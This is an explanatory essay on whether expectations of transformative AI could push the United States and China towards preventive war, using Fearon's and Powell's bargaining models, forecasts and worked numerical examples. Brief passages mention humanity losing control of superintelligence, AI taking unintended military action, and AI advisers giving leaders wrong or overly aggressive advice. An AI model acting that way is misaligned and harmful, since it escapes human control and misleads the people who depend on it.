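# How expectations of transformative AI affect the incentives for great-power conflict

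## What does it mean for a government to expect transformative AI soon?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change economic output and military power as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether such systems will arrive, but governments have to plan anyway. Some researchers fear that a government that expects a rival to get there first would become more willing to use force or other pressure against that rival while it still can. The rival may promise not to exploit its future strength, but it can't bind itself to that promise, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Others expect nuclear weapons, the damage a war would do and doubt about the technology to hold governments back. The question mainly concerns the United States and China because their companies lead the field.

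### The terms

Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker, defined "transformative AI" by its effect in 2016, as future AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. As *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, it is unclear what would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, instead defined it as AI that replaces people in at least half of all economically useful work. Neither definition covers military power, which a defence ministry would consider first.

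The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what an AI system can do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines it as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller also requires that AGI be able to improve itself and create new applications without human help, because enthusiasts base their forecasts of explosive growth on that ability. AI's effects don't depend only on whether it is general. A large collection of narrow systems could take over half of all work, while an AGI that was very expensive to run might change little for some years.

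Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in all strategically important fields. Some experts surveyed in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) set a higher threshold, the combined intelligence of humanity.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over other states so large that its holder can get its way against any rival and keep that position. Building superintelligence does not guarantee such a lead. If two states built it in the same month, neither would have a decisive advantage over the other.

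### Five beliefs in one

An official who says that transformative AI is coming soon may be expressing beliefs about when it will arrive, how large its effects will be, how quickly they will follow, and how long the first mover's lead will last, with more or less confidence in each. These beliefs vary independently, so two governments could agree on the arrival date but disagree about the dangers that would make it frightening, such as large, sudden effects or a lasting lead for a rival.

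Forecasts from 2026 of when transformative AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. Some of the earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, its forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. A much later forecast comes from the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*,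 the panel counts a system as AGI if it outdoes a top-tenth professional in 90 per cent of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Its median date is 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The cost limit and the assumption about slowdowns explain some of the gap, but hardly two decades of it, so the two groups seem to disagree about how fast AI will progress as well as about definitions. The early view has also appeared in the defence press. The news site Defense One ran an article by Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline saying that superintelligent AI may come as soon as 2027.

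How large the effects would be is a separate matter. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines:

- Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to be able to neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply.
- Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect equally powerful systems, but think that humanity will lose control of them.
- Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order.

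A government of the third persuasion could expect transformative AI in 2027 and see it as a trade problem, while one of the first persuasion would see the survival of the state at stake. Mueller lists what advocates of AGI have promised its owner: offensive military and cyber power that nobody can withstand, defences good enough to stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate a rival's political system. Some of these promises could come true without the others, and only some bear directly on a war.

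Expectations can also differ on speed, meaning the time between the technology's arrival and its effects on power. AGI that arrived in 2027 but took ten years to spread through armies and factories would leave a rival more time to respond than AGI that arrived in 2032 and spread within months. Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries would take more than a few years to absorb the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, makes a similar point in an interview for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI. He says the military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces assimilate the technology. Pruet and colleagues distinguish AI whose capabilities improve gradually as a country puts in more resources from AI whose capabilities jump. They also describe a mixed case, "spiky" AI with extraordinary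 ability in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. They argue that a state is less likely to escalate if it believes it has time to respond.

The fourth belief is about whether a lead in AI would last. The argument that it would is that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the quality of the best existing systems sets the pace of further progress, so whoever is ahead moves faster and the gap widens. On this reasoning, a small lead at the right moment becomes insurmountable. The main objection is that rivals can copy or steal the leader's work. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put China about seven months behind the United States, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues, despite their early forecast dates, think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if an American company trained one in the near future,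 and perhaps the model as well. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first mover's advantage will be both overwhelming and enduring. Both conditions are necessary, because a seven-month lead could be decisive if the effects came within weeks and nobody could catch up, but would matter very little if the effects took a decade.

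Expectations also differ in how confidently they are held, and forecasts have swung widely within a single year, even among the same people. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. By April 2026, one of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The jump to 2027 followed in November, mostly because of a single piece of evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (a plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Infobae's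 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to censor the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

The models behind such dates are also sensitive to their assumptions. METR's February research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one parameter in the AI Futures model of the time could move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. None of this is a reason to dismiss the early dates. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.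 That record should make readers wary of the 2050 median, although a forecaster can misjudge 18 months of progress and still be right that the final steps to transformative AI will take a long time.

Heads of government get a cruder picture. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, says that decision-makers hear from one side that AI will wipe out humanity and from the other that it cannot do simple sums. A leader who sees a one-in-ten chance of losing the state may find that chance intolerable, or may prefer to wait because another year will bring better information. Governments can also prepare for transformative AI without expecting it soon. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) urge national security leaders to prepare whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology, so a government's preparations are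 weak evidence that it holds any particular forecast.

### Force, coercion and what holds them back

A preventive attack is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a state destroys a rival's data centres because the systems in them might defeat its defences in three years. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent, for example by launching its missiles when it sees the enemy about to launch. Writers on AI often blur the two. Pruet and colleagues, for instance, write of a "preemptive attack" where the weaker side merely fears its rival's future capabilities. The stricter usage is worth keeping because an imminent attack may leave traces, such as forces on the move, whereas the case for prevention rests on a forecast.

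Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack loosely, to include cyberattacks and other means associated with armed force but not the tools of normal peaceful competition. Sanctions and export controls are borderline cases, because a government can use them either to compete or to coerce. The methods that are clearly more than competition range from cyberattacks, the manipulation of AI models, sabotage and the assassination of researchers, through naval blockade and missile strikes on chip factories, data centres or the power stations that supply them, to general war. Threatening to use any of these methods is also coercion. The methods differ in how destructive and outrageous they are, and in how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. AI facilities could also become targets in a war that began over something else, such as Taiwan.

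Even when leaders have a motive for war, Mueller writes, an AI race will cause one only if deterrence also fails, meaning that leaders conclude force is a good idea despite its likely consequences. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. For an AI programme, that means air and cyber defences, concealment, sturdier buildings and enough spare capacity that losing one data centre changes little. Denial works less well when an attempt costs very little, as some attacks on AI do, because an attacker with poor odds can keep trying. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening retaliation. Its best-known form is the secure second strike, which relies on nuclear forces that can retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Punishment requires knowing who attacked, which is obvious after a large missile strike but may not be after a training run is corrupted.

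### What AI will do and what leaders think it will do

A government acts on its expectations, which can be wrong. Mueller concludes that deterrence and stability depend less on the actual rate of progress towards AGI, and the actual consequences of reaching it, than on what decision-makers believe about them. For example, the collection's editors write that an AI-enabled first strike that disarms a nuclear power may be technically impossible, but fear that a rival is close to achieving one could still prompt an attack. Conversely, a government that wrongly thought AI was mostly hype would do nothing while a rival pulled ahead. If a government does attack, the facts determine whether the strike succeeds and how the victim can respond.

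Each side must also guess what the other expects, and can easily project its own fears onto the other. Mueller warns that China's leaders might not want to stop American progress. They might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and count on using them better. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. If so, an American government that assumed China was panicking would be preparing for an attack that nobody in Beijing was considering, and its preparations could give Beijing a new reason to worry. What the two governments believe is an empirical question. Burdette and Demelash set the technical dispute aside and ask what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued. Even on that assumption, they judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms.

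## Why can an expected shift in power make war look worthwhile?

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep. Two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should therefore be able to agree on something close to that result in advance and avoid the damage. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war. Even if each side expected to gain more than it would lose by fighting, both would still have done better to settle, so an explanation has to show what prevented a settlement that both preferred to war.

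### The bargain that should exist

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. On average, war is worth $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. Political scientists call this set of splits the bargaining range. It exists because fighting is costly, and it widens if leaders dislike gambling with the fate of the state, as most do (Fearon says Hitler may have been an exception).

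Even when one state is much stronger, some peaceful splits are better for both states than war. If one of the two states had an 80 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to it and nothing to its opponent, so both would prefer any split that gave the stronger state between $60 and $100. The weaker state would give up a lot but avoid a war. In general, with war costs measured as a share of the prize, a state's peaceful share can lie anywhere from its chance of winning minus its own costs to its chance of winning plus its rival's costs.

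Fearon gives three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach the bargain: they may have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the thing in dispute may be indivisible.

### Hidden strength

If both states in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would hold out for $80 and no split could satisfy them. They can't resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, because each has a reason to exaggerate and because some strengths disappear once the enemy knows about them. According to Fearon, Japan's leaders knew far better than Russia's how well their reformed army could fight before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. They would have accepted a compromise, but the Russians saw no need for one because they thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan could not prove its strength by announcing it, and explaining how it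 planned to win would have made winning harder.

AI programmes are hard to assess from outside. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence, points out that satellites can help estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres but cannot show what algorithms run in them. The problem will grow if companies keep their best models to themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), adds that existing tests of AI ability are imprecise and often wrong, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that a long, ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and concludes that a faster and more open race might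 be safer.

More openness would not settle every disagreement, however. Fearon distinguishes disagreements caused by private information from honest differences in judgement about a complicated question. Strictly rational governments with identical evidence should reach identical estimates, but real governments often don't. AI forecasts vary widely even when they rely on much the same public evidence, which suggests that governments will disagree about AI too. Washington and Beijing could read the same test results, hide nothing, and still disagree about who would win a war in 2030.

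Better information can also make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. Britain made concessions to Germany while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, then turned to war as it became more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Delaney favours transparency about AI but admits that a country might become more worried as it learned more about its rival's progress. Knowing how fast a rival is advancing will not reassure a country if the obstacle to a settlement is that nobody can trust the rival's future behaviour.

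### Indivisible prizes

A dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold, helped bring about the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in theory cause a war, but he doubts that many have, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on another issue. As late as 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it.

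Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a bargain. If a war over a throne would give one side a 60 per cent chance of winning it, the two sides could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the war. The obstacle is a commitment problem rather than the indivisibility of the prize, because the loser would refuse to accept the draw.

On Powell's argument, a decisive strategic advantage is dangerous because rivals would have no guarantee that the first country to gain it would share the proceeds, not because only one of them can have it. That country could in principle share them, and Delaney thinks a share in the resulting abundance would look very attractive next to a nuclear war.

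### Why a stronger state's promise is worth so little

Suppose that state A is declining and state B is rising. A may still be the more powerful of the two, but it is declining in that it expects to do worse in a future war than in a war today. A country that expected to lose its monopoly on AGI would be in A's position. Burdette and Demelash think a war to preserve such a monopoly is more likely than a war to prevent one from forming.

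B can make concessions now, up to everything currently in dispute. It can also promise to make further concessions later and not to exploit its coming strength, but once it is stronger it will be able to break those promises. If A stands to lose more in the future than B can hand over today, B has no credible offer that matches what A could expect from an immediate war. In Fearon's account, this can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly and would prefer peace.

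A declining state doesn't have to fear invasion to attack its rival. Fearon argues that it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival has grown stronger. The United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 even though it did not expect Iraqi troops to reach America. On his reading, it wanted to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the world's oil and the bargaining power that came with it. Similarly, a government that expected its rival to lead in AI might fear years of demands over trade, territory and alliances that it could no longer refuse. The government has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to such demands, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would not need to fight now. A nuclear arsenal that survived the arrival of advanced AI might have that effect.

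A state that breaks its word normally loses some trade and cooperation with other countries. Delaney argues that a decisive strategic advantage would remove even this modest check, since nobody could punish the state that held one. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage. A reader who had spent part of a year on the question put the chance below 10 per cent, because hardly any of the weapons people imagine would reliably defeat a nuclear second strike. Another reader expected rivals to see superintelligence mostly as a commercial product and to notice its military uses only gradually, as happened with ordinary computers.

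Most declines don't lead to war, and Powell explains which ones might. Each side can secure some expected payoff by fighting. Add the two payoffs together and they come to less than the whole prize, because war wastes part of it. That wasted part is the surplus that a peaceful settlement would save. Bargaining fails when the amount that the rising state can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus. For very patient states, the condition for war reduces to

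Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a fall of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a third, the fall has to exceed 50 points. If it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough. The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. When the same loss is spread over twenty years, the rising state can compensate its rival a little at a time, and no single year's loss is worth a war.

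Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. In one, striking first improves a state's odds of winning, so a state that holds back gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, since Europe's great powers had lived at peace with the weapons they possessed in July 1914. In the other, the disputed object is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Advanced chips are similar because whoever obtains them can build stronger AI systems and bargain harder next time. Powell's analysis suggests that small concessions of this sort are fairly safe unless one of them produces a large jump in the recipient's chance of winning.

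### A worked example

The following numbers illustrate how the parts of the argument fit together. They are not estimates for any real country.

A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 1 today and G later. A would win a war with probability p now and p′ later. The discount factor δ is the weight that A gives to later gains compared with present ones. A's war costs, including any sanctions, are c, and d is the share of the later prize that war destroys. If A fights now, it can expect

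p + δGp(1 − d) − c

If A keeps the peace, it gets at most

1 + δp′G

because B can give up the whole of today's prize, but later A will get only what its weaker position commands. War therefore pays when

δG[p(1 − d) − p′] > 1 − p + c

The left side is what A loses by waiting, and the right side is what it loses by fighting. The loss from fighting is the part of today's prize that A would have received in peace but can't expect to win, plus the costs of war. If δ is 0.9, p is 0.5 and c is 0.3, the right side is 0.8, and the left side has to exceed that for war to be worthwhile.

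| Case | Later prize (G) | A's later chance of winning (p′) | Share of later prize destroyed (d) | Left side | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.09 | Peace |
| Broad growth | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.45 | Peace |
| Lopsided growth | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.8 | War |
| Lopsided growth, destructive war | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.675 | Peace |

A fivefold increase in the prize doesn't make war worthwhile if A keeps most of its relative position. If A's chance of winning had stayed at 0.5, the left side would have been zero however large the prize became. If war also destroyed some of the prize, growth would have been a reason for peace. Rendall and colleagues mention other ways AI-driven growth could calm international politics, such as by making scarcity a less common cause of conflict. They also note that writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth. The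 case of lopsided growth shows why, because by not fighting, A would give up an even chance at a prize of 5 for a position worth a tenth of that prize.

Growth magnifies any loss of position. With p′ at 0.4, war would become worthwhile for A once the later prize was about nine times as large as today's. Without growth, the later prize would still be worth only 1, and A would choose peace even if it were certain to lose any later war. A government therefore has a stronger incentive for war if it expects AI to bring both explosive growth and a lasting lead for its rival. Fearon himself, in his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could shift the odds that far between nuclear powers.

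A could prefer war even if it thought its position would probably not collapse. Suppose it gives lopsided growth a probability of q and slow change a probability of 1 − q. A does better by fighting when 1.8q + 0.09(1 − q) exceeds 0.8, or when q is above about 0.42. Delaney's estimate of more than 50 per cent is above that threshold, and his reader's estimate of less than 10 per cent is below it. But both estimates assume that one country has already developed superintelligence alone, so q also depends on how likely that is. If A thought there was a 50 per cent chance of that happening, and a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage would follow, q would be only 0.3 and A would wait.

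The destruction that war would cause makes it less attractive. In the lopsided-growth case, A switches from war to peace once fighting would destroy more than about 44 per cent of the later prize. A large nuclear war would surely destroy more than that, so A's choice depends a good deal on whether it believes its attack would start one.

A's choice also depends heavily on what B offers now. The figure of 0.8 assumes that B gives A everything in dispute today. If B offered only an even split, the figure would drop to 0.3, and A would fight in the case of broad growth as well. A rising power may be tempted to concede nothing because it expects to grow stronger, but refusing could provoke a war over a decline that its rival would otherwise have tolerated.

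The example may be too pessimistic, because B would also suffer losses from fighting a later war and could credibly promise A as much as p′G plus the losses it would avoid. Even with lopsided growth, A would choose peace if B's losses from fighting would exceed about 1.1, a little over a fifth of the later prize, and B gave A the full amount it gained by avoiding war. B might well give less. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising state makes the demands and keeps that gain for itself, which leaves the declining state with less than p′G.

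### Relaxing the assumptions

The example treats each country as a single decision-maker. Fearon does the same, though he thinks it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to keep power after a victory than after a compromise. Such a faction may choose a war that leaves the country as a whole worse off, because its domestic opponents can't credibly promise to compensate it once they are in office. This can happen without any shift in power between the two countries. By the same logic, leaders who expected a war to drive them from office might accept a steep national decline. Divided government also weakens promises. Powell mentions that one Congress cannot bind another. An American president's pledge not to exploit a lead in AI would be no more secure once a successor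 took office.

A more serious difficulty is that both theorists assume war settles the dispute. In Fearon's model the winner imposes its preferred outcome permanently, and in Powell's basic model the loser ceases to exist. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting would solve a commitment problem unless it destroyed one of the states. A loser that survives can recover, and then the winner faces the same rising rival again.

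This objection is especially strong for attacks on AI programmes. Missiles can destroy a data centre, but most of the country's engineers, knowledge and industry would remain. Suppose an attack in the lopsided-growth case preserved A's present standing for only part of the later prize. With the other numbers unchanged, that part would have to be nearly half for the attack to be worthwhile. A might lose less in a limited strike than in a full war, but even if it lost nothing, the strike would have to preserve its standing for more than a quarter of the prize. A government might think this achievable if it expected to use the delay to reach superintelligence first, but not if it expected its rival to rebuild within a year.

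The example also leaves out transfers of future power. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. He interprets the old European practice of compensation, in which powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals matching gains, in this way. In the case of lopsided growth, B could avert war by sharing enough technology to raise A's later chance of winning from 0.1 to about a third. If B does so before the shift, A doesn't have to rely on a promise about how B will behave afterwards. AI models are easier to transfer than provinces, although A would want to know that B wasn't keeping a better model for itself. Espionage can have the same effect without B's consent. If B prefers to keep its lead, it needs a way to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests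 that this would be most feasible with rivals who are still uncertain whether the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it.

War can also look worthwhile when no shift in power is coming. Powell points out that deterring a rival costs money every year, while a successful war would end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the burden of staying ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. He feared that carrying it indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. Eisenhower apparently thought that deterrence would work but worried about paying for it indefinitely. In the simplest version of Powell's model, at least one of two patient states prefers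 war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than armaments permanently absorb. An AI race with no end could impose a similar burden, though the United States carried the nuclear one for decades without starting such a war.

A preventive war can't be predicted even when all the conditions for one hold. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon himself is cautious about his best-known case, Germany in July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, which made them much readier to risk a general war, but when the crisis began they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia.

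## Which beliefs about AI push states towards force, and which towards patience?

A government convinced that a rival's AI will leave it weaker may still not attack, because an attack might fail or make matters worse. The published version of Burdette and Demelash's paper for RAND, an American research institute, lists four variables such a government would have to weigh: the kind of power shift it expects, how well the available forms of attack would work, what it would lose by using them, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. Clark (2025) quotes this version at length in *Import AI 430*.

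### What makes an attack tempting

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will cause explosive growth and give its owner decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders must also believe that a lead in AI research will turn into power. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic or military benefit. A country also needs what the report calls a theory of victory, an account of how better AI will produce a result worth having. A government that accepts this will worry less about how well a rival's models score on tests than about whether the rival's armed forces can use them.

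How well a state expects an attack to work depends on how it thinks AGI gets built. If progress requires enormous data centres, a few missiles or good malware could cause a long delay. If it depends more on ideas, the same attack would destroy expensive buildings, but the researchers could carry on elsewhere. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for any country that relies on very large ones. An attack also becomes less useful as a project nears completion, because a finished model can be copied to other sites.

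The harms to an attacker include retaliation, lost trade and damage to its own AI industry, which is as easy to hit as its rival's. These harms matter less if the attacker expects to fight the rival sooner or later, because it then compares a war today with a worse war in five years rather than with peace. Burdette and Demelash also count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict of this kind.

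A rough formula shows how these beliefs combine. It is an illustration, not part of their paper. Let L be what a government would lose if its rival gained a large lead in AI and exploited it. Let q be the chance that the rival gains such a lead, h the chance that it would then exploit it, e the chance that an attack would prevent this, and c the expected cost of attacking. An attack looks worthwhile when

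q × h × e × L > c

If q, h and e are each one half, the loss has to be more than eight times the cost of the attack to justify it. A leader can find a rival's AI very frightening and still expect a much smaller loss than that. This helps to explain why Burdette and Demelash, after working through three scenarios in which pressure for prevention might lead to military action, judge war unlikely in absolute terms. They write that leaders might still gamble if they believed that AGI would put them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. In the formula, q, h and e would then all be close to 1 and c would be fairly small.

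The estimate applies to war, which is a narrower category than attack. The May 2025 working paper compared how likely different preventive wars were. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive attacks but keeps the low estimate for war. The change matters because a government could corrupt a rival's training run without either country going to war. Such an attack might have such small downsides that even a modest fear would justify it.

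Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an awkward choice for anyone who advises governments. If leaders are more dangerous once they believe in powerful AI, it may be better not to convince them. But an adviser who persuades a minister that AGI is coming can also explain that bombing data centres may gain only a few months and could start a war. The minister to worry about is one who has heard only that AGI is coming.

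### The leader and the laggard

Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent a rival from gaining one. The state with the monopoly is the declining state here, because it has an advantage to lose.

Several of the four variables suggest that a leader has more reason to use force than a laggard. A laggard has to act on a forecast. It may suspect that its rival's next model will be decisive, but it has never seen a decisive model, and if it waits for proof it may be too late. A leader that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and what it would mean for a rival to acquire it. The leader may also have better means of attack, including cyber tools that its AGI helped to build, and better defences against retaliation. The laggard would be attacking an opponent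 that was about to become more dangerous, or already had.

A successful attack would also achieve different things for the laggard and the leader. If the laggard destroys its rival's data centres, it gains time, but it still needs to build AGI itself or repeat the attack later. The leader already has what it wants and needs only to delay everyone else. The laggard could more easily steal or copy the technology instead. The leader can guard its secrets and restrict exports, but neither will stop a capable rival indefinitely.

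Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be:

| | Laggard trying to prevent a monopoly | Leader trying to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival gains a dangerous capability (q) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the rival would exploit it (h) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attack would prevent this (e) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| How many times its cost the prevented loss must exceed | 13.3 | 4.4 |

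With these numbers, the laggard needs a motive three times as strong as the leader's, relative to the cost of attacking, before it attacks. It might well have one, because a laggard that fails to prevent a monopoly might end up taking orders, while a leader that loses its monopoly returns to rough equality, which is about where the United States and China are now and which both have survived. If the laggard's government thinks its loss would be more than three times as bad as the leader's, relative to the cost of attacking, the laggard is the more dangerous of the two.

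To attack a nuclear-armed rival without unacceptable losses, the country leading in AI would also need AGI to have weakened the rival's ability to hit back. But a leader with that much of an advantage could probably get its way by threats alone, for example by demanding that the rival halt its AI programme. Without that advantage, it would risk nuclear retaliation to keep a lead of uncertain value. The temptation to attack is therefore strongest when the leader's advantage is large enough to win a limited fight but too small to make the rival give in. Whether AI would ever put a country in that position depends largely on how it affects nuclear deterrence.

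The finding also has little bearing on the present, when nobody has a monopoly. The United States leads China by only months. If it reached AGI first and expected China to follow within the year, it would have very little time to decide whether a monopoly was worth fighting for, and the officials deciding would have only just learned what the technology could do.

### Reasons to wait

A country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to start a war over it. It already expects to get what it wants without fighting, and war would put its data centres, chip supplies and electricity at risk. A country that expects to come a close second can also be patient if it thinks it can copy the winner's work before the winner can do it much harm.

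Two governments are more likely to fight when both are optimistic about winning a war, but less likely to fight when both are optimistic about winning an AI race. If both expect to win the race, neither has much reason to attack, even though at least one of them must be wrong. But as the race goes on, one side is likely to notice that it is losing, and by then its rival may be close to finishing. A long period of calm is therefore weak evidence that the calm will continue.

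Uncertainty about AGI can push states towards either force or patience. A summary of the published study in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is. Which effect is stronger depends on what a government expects to learn by waiting.

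Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival's AI will do it serious harm. An attack would prevent a loss of 10 if the danger is real, but would itself cause a loss of 2 either way. Attacking now is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2, or 1, so it looks better than never attacking. But if the government could learn within a year whether the danger was real, and could attack just as effectively then, waiting would be worth 0.3 × (10 − 2), or 2.4, because the government would attack only if the danger was real. Waiting remains better even if the rival uses the year to protect its programme, so long as a later attack would still prevent a little more than half of the loss.

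A government that expects gradual AI progress can wait another year to collect more evidence, but one that expects a sudden jump may think that clear proof of danger will come too late for it to act. Clark likewise expects the risk to be lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces.

To be useful, waiting also has to produce information, and it may not. A government could watch a rival for a year and end up just as unsure, with worse options, if the rival keeps its best models inside its laboratories or if the government decides that its spies have been fooled.

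A government that expects a rival to lose control of a superintelligence that would then threaten everybody has a strong reason to stop its development, even if the rival means no harm. If the rival shares that fear, both countries would gain by stopping, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative dangers of this kind to a game-theory model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. It is worse if only one government is afraid, because it would see its rival as reckless, and the rival would take its warnings for an attempt to hold back a competitor.

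### War for gain, and war by other routes

Preventive attack is only one of the ways in which AI might lead to war. Four RAND researchers, Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, describe six in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025:

- AI could shift the balance of power and give a state new opportunities for aggression.
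- A state could attack to prevent a shift that favours its rival.
- AI could reduce the human and material costs of war, and so make aggression look cheaper.
- Economic and social upheaval could tempt leaders to deflect public anger towards a foreign enemy.
- AI could take military action that nobody intended, because of an accident or a loss of control.
- AI advisers could give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

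Opportunism requires a different belief from prevention. A preventive attacker expects to grow weaker relative to its rival, while an opportunist believes it has just gained an advantage. Imagine a country whose AI makes its drones and cyber weapons much better than anybody else's for perhaps two years. It might use that time to seize territory it had always wanted, without attacking its rival's data centres. A country can easily have both motives if it leads in military AI today but expects its rival's more advanced models to mature in 2029.

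A belief in rapid AI progress can be dangerous even if it doesn't lead to an attack on AI. A government that expected to be too weak to settle a territorial dispute later might try to settle it by force now. Outsiders would see an ordinary war over territory, and the leaders themselves might never describe it as a war about AI. Such a government would hold back if it believed that a rival with superior AI could later retake the territory.

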